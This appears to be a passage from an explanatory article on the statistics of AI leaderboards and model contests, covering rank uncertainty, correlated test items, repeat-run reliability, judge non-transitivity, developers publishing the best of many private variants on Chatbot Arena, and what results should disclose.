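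Neighbours in a long ranking are usually much less than 64 points apart, so their order is often meaningless. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared each of 394 models with the one directly below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better. Organisers can avoid this problem by publishing a range of ranks, such as "third to eighth", instead of a single rank.

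### Running the same motion again

All of these numbers assume independent matches. Repeated debates on one motion aren't independent, because a model that has a good argument about preschool subsidies has it every time. If r is the correlation between two results on the same motion, then n debates with m on each motion are worth only about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose r is 0.2 and the organisers run 240 debates. With 24 debates on each of ten motions, the formula gives 43, which usually isn't enough to detect a 64-point lead. With two debates on each of 120 motions, it gives 200. New motions are therefore worth much more than repeats. To get an honest margin of error, organisers can draw whole motions at random from their results, with replacement, recalculate the ratings, and repeat this a thousand times or so. Drawing individual debates would make the margin too small.

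Repeating a test shows how much a model varies from one run to the next. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. For one prompt, models had to count how many of the front mugs in a picture of coffee mugs had no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

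The researchers scored the models in three ways. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct. Family pass@4 credits a model if it succeeds at least once in repeated attempts. Family pass^4 credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
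| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The best models can solve every family of problems, but not every time. The gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The best model fails about one family in 13, which Rojas describes as one easy question in 13. On a single attempt, the top five models fail only one time in 25 to 50.

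The errors also seem to cluster. If every answer had an independent 96% to 98% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 52% to 72% of the time. The actual scores are much higher, so the models must fail repeatedly on some families and almost never on others. Images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. A higher effort setting therefore won't make a model equally reliable on every kind of question.

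The error rates would be lower on ordinary easy questions, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of four or five points, so the order of the top models is less certain than the headlines suggest.

In a trivia contest, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 questions without a mistake. Luck may therefore decide a single match between two such models. Organisers should repeat at least a sample of matches several times under identical settings and report how often the winner changes.

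### What one number hides

A rating puts every model on a single scale, but results don't always fit one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. This can happen in quizbowl if a fast but reckless player does well against slow opponents and badly against careful ones. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, so the ratings don't show that every match has a favourite.

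An uneven schedule can make the ratings badly wrong, even though the contestants haven't changed. If A and B play 90 times, B and C play 90 times, and A and C play only ten times, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 51 points above B and B 51 points above C. It predicts that A will beat C 64% of the time, but A actually wins 40%.

Model judges can create cycles of their own. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from groups of three models. Its preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models were far apart in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21 to 23% in every group. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo apparently did little better than chance.

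When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the cycles disappeared, provided that the model was shown each pair of answers in both orders. But the sizes of the wins still didn't fit a single scale. Many automatic rankings compare every model with one fixed opponent, and Xu and colleagues found that the ranking changed when they switched that opponent from Llama-3-70B to Claude-3-Opus.

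They have every model play every other and fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. For 20 models, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The gain is small and takes ten times as many comparisons, though they also describe a version that needs only five opponents for each new model, chosen much as Cao and Zhao chose theirs. Both judges are now old, and a better judge should produce fewer cycles. But with the better of these two, close contests produced the most cycles, and a ranking is supposed to settle close contests.

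Ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 matches among four models on two kinds of task, one more common early on and the other later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the early kind and 20% on the later kind. When the researchers retired D halfway through, its early losses stayed in the record, and it had no chance to make up for them on the tasks it was good at. This changed the final order of all four models. An annual debate contest that changes its topics could have the same problem if it keeps old models' ratings, so it should bring back a few of those models each year as a common reference.

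Publishing the full table of results for each pair of models alongside the ratings takes almost no extra work. It lets readers look for cycles and see how far a model's rating depends on beating weak opponents.

### Testing in private and publishing the best

A developer can also improve its rank by entering many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Chatbot Arena battles involving 243 models and found that a few companies had been doing this. Meta tested 27 anonymous versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

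A developer can get a higher top score by luck alone if it enters many copies of the same model. Suppose it enters 27 identical copies and each gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of about six points, and the highest will on average be about 13 points above the model's true rating. With only 1,000 votes each, the highest will on average be about 22 points above it.

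Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this. They entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the models they entered and competes with the companies they criticise.

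Arena replied that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Any difference between identical copies had to be luck, and a company that could publish only the higher score would benefit from that luck.

The operators had a better case on the size of the effect. The study reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of the simulated scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in after release. Eleven points is close to what luck alone would produce by the calculation above. If the old votes stay in the total, adding an equal number of new ones halves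 the error. Scoring the model only on votes cast after release would remove the error entirely.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about versions that really differ. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, but the winning model is the one that best pleases Arena's voters, which may not be the best model. Willison objected that Arena's first response skipped this issue, since the rules encouraged companies to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but one. In a debate tournament with a known judge, a developer could likewise try many versions and enter the one that best suited the judge's taste.

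Access to the site's data can have a similar effect, and OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of that data. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model without data from Arena battles and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live site. That is fair, but a model that improves on one kind of prompt and not on an exam has probably adapted to the test.

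An outsider usually can't know how many versions of a model a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could have been before a published lead stops being significant. A single comparison needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors to be significant in their test. If the developer picked the best of 27 versions, the lead has to be larger, but not as large as for 27 unrelated models, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. In their examples, the 27 versions count as between 5 and 19 independent tries, which raises the required lead to between about 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. The top model on an earlier edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.6. Whether that lead is significant therefore depends on whether the developer tried other versions and how similar they were, which only the developer knows.

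### What Arena has changed since

In May 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, introduced a "provisional" label for the scores of models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once. The label stayed until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had stopped appearing in battles without announcement, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena replaced the provisional label with a "preliminary" one for any model that had been tested anonymously.

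Companies can still test as many versions of a model as the system has room for, see the results in private and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make every score public and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, at three for example. Arena's April 2026 policy adopts neither proposal, but it does require a company that lists a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena still shows leading models more often than others, but says it weights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings.

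In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for two biases in battles that start in the middle of a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry formula and estimates both terms along with the models' strengths. If the left side is worth 20 points, for example, two equal models should split their battles 53 to 47 in favour of the left, so winning that often on the left does not raise a model's rating. A debate organiser can add similar terms for speaking order or for the easier side of a motion.

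By June 2026 the site had annualised revenue of $100 million from selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Some of its customers are therefore companies that it ranks. This makes it more important that outsiders can check the ranking, though it doesn't mean the ranking is biased. In 2025 the operators promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

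### What to publish with a result

Some organisations already publish much of what a reader needs. The methodology page Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for example, covers its general testing parameters, prompts and methods of extracting answers, and gives version numbers for many of its tests. A published contest result should disclose:

- the exact version and host of each model, and whether the public can use that version
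- the effort setting, time and word limits, tools, prompts and cost per match for each model
- how many versions of each model its developer tested, with all their scores
- how the organisers chose the questions or motions, and how many there were
- who or what judged the matches, and how the judge did on tests for bias
- the number of draws, refusals, blocked replies and technical failures, and how each one counted
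- the results for every pair of models, including the number of matches
- the rating method, with margins of error that allow for repeated motions
- how often the winner changed when the organisers ran the same match again
- who paid for the contest, and whether any contestant's developer is a customer of the organiser
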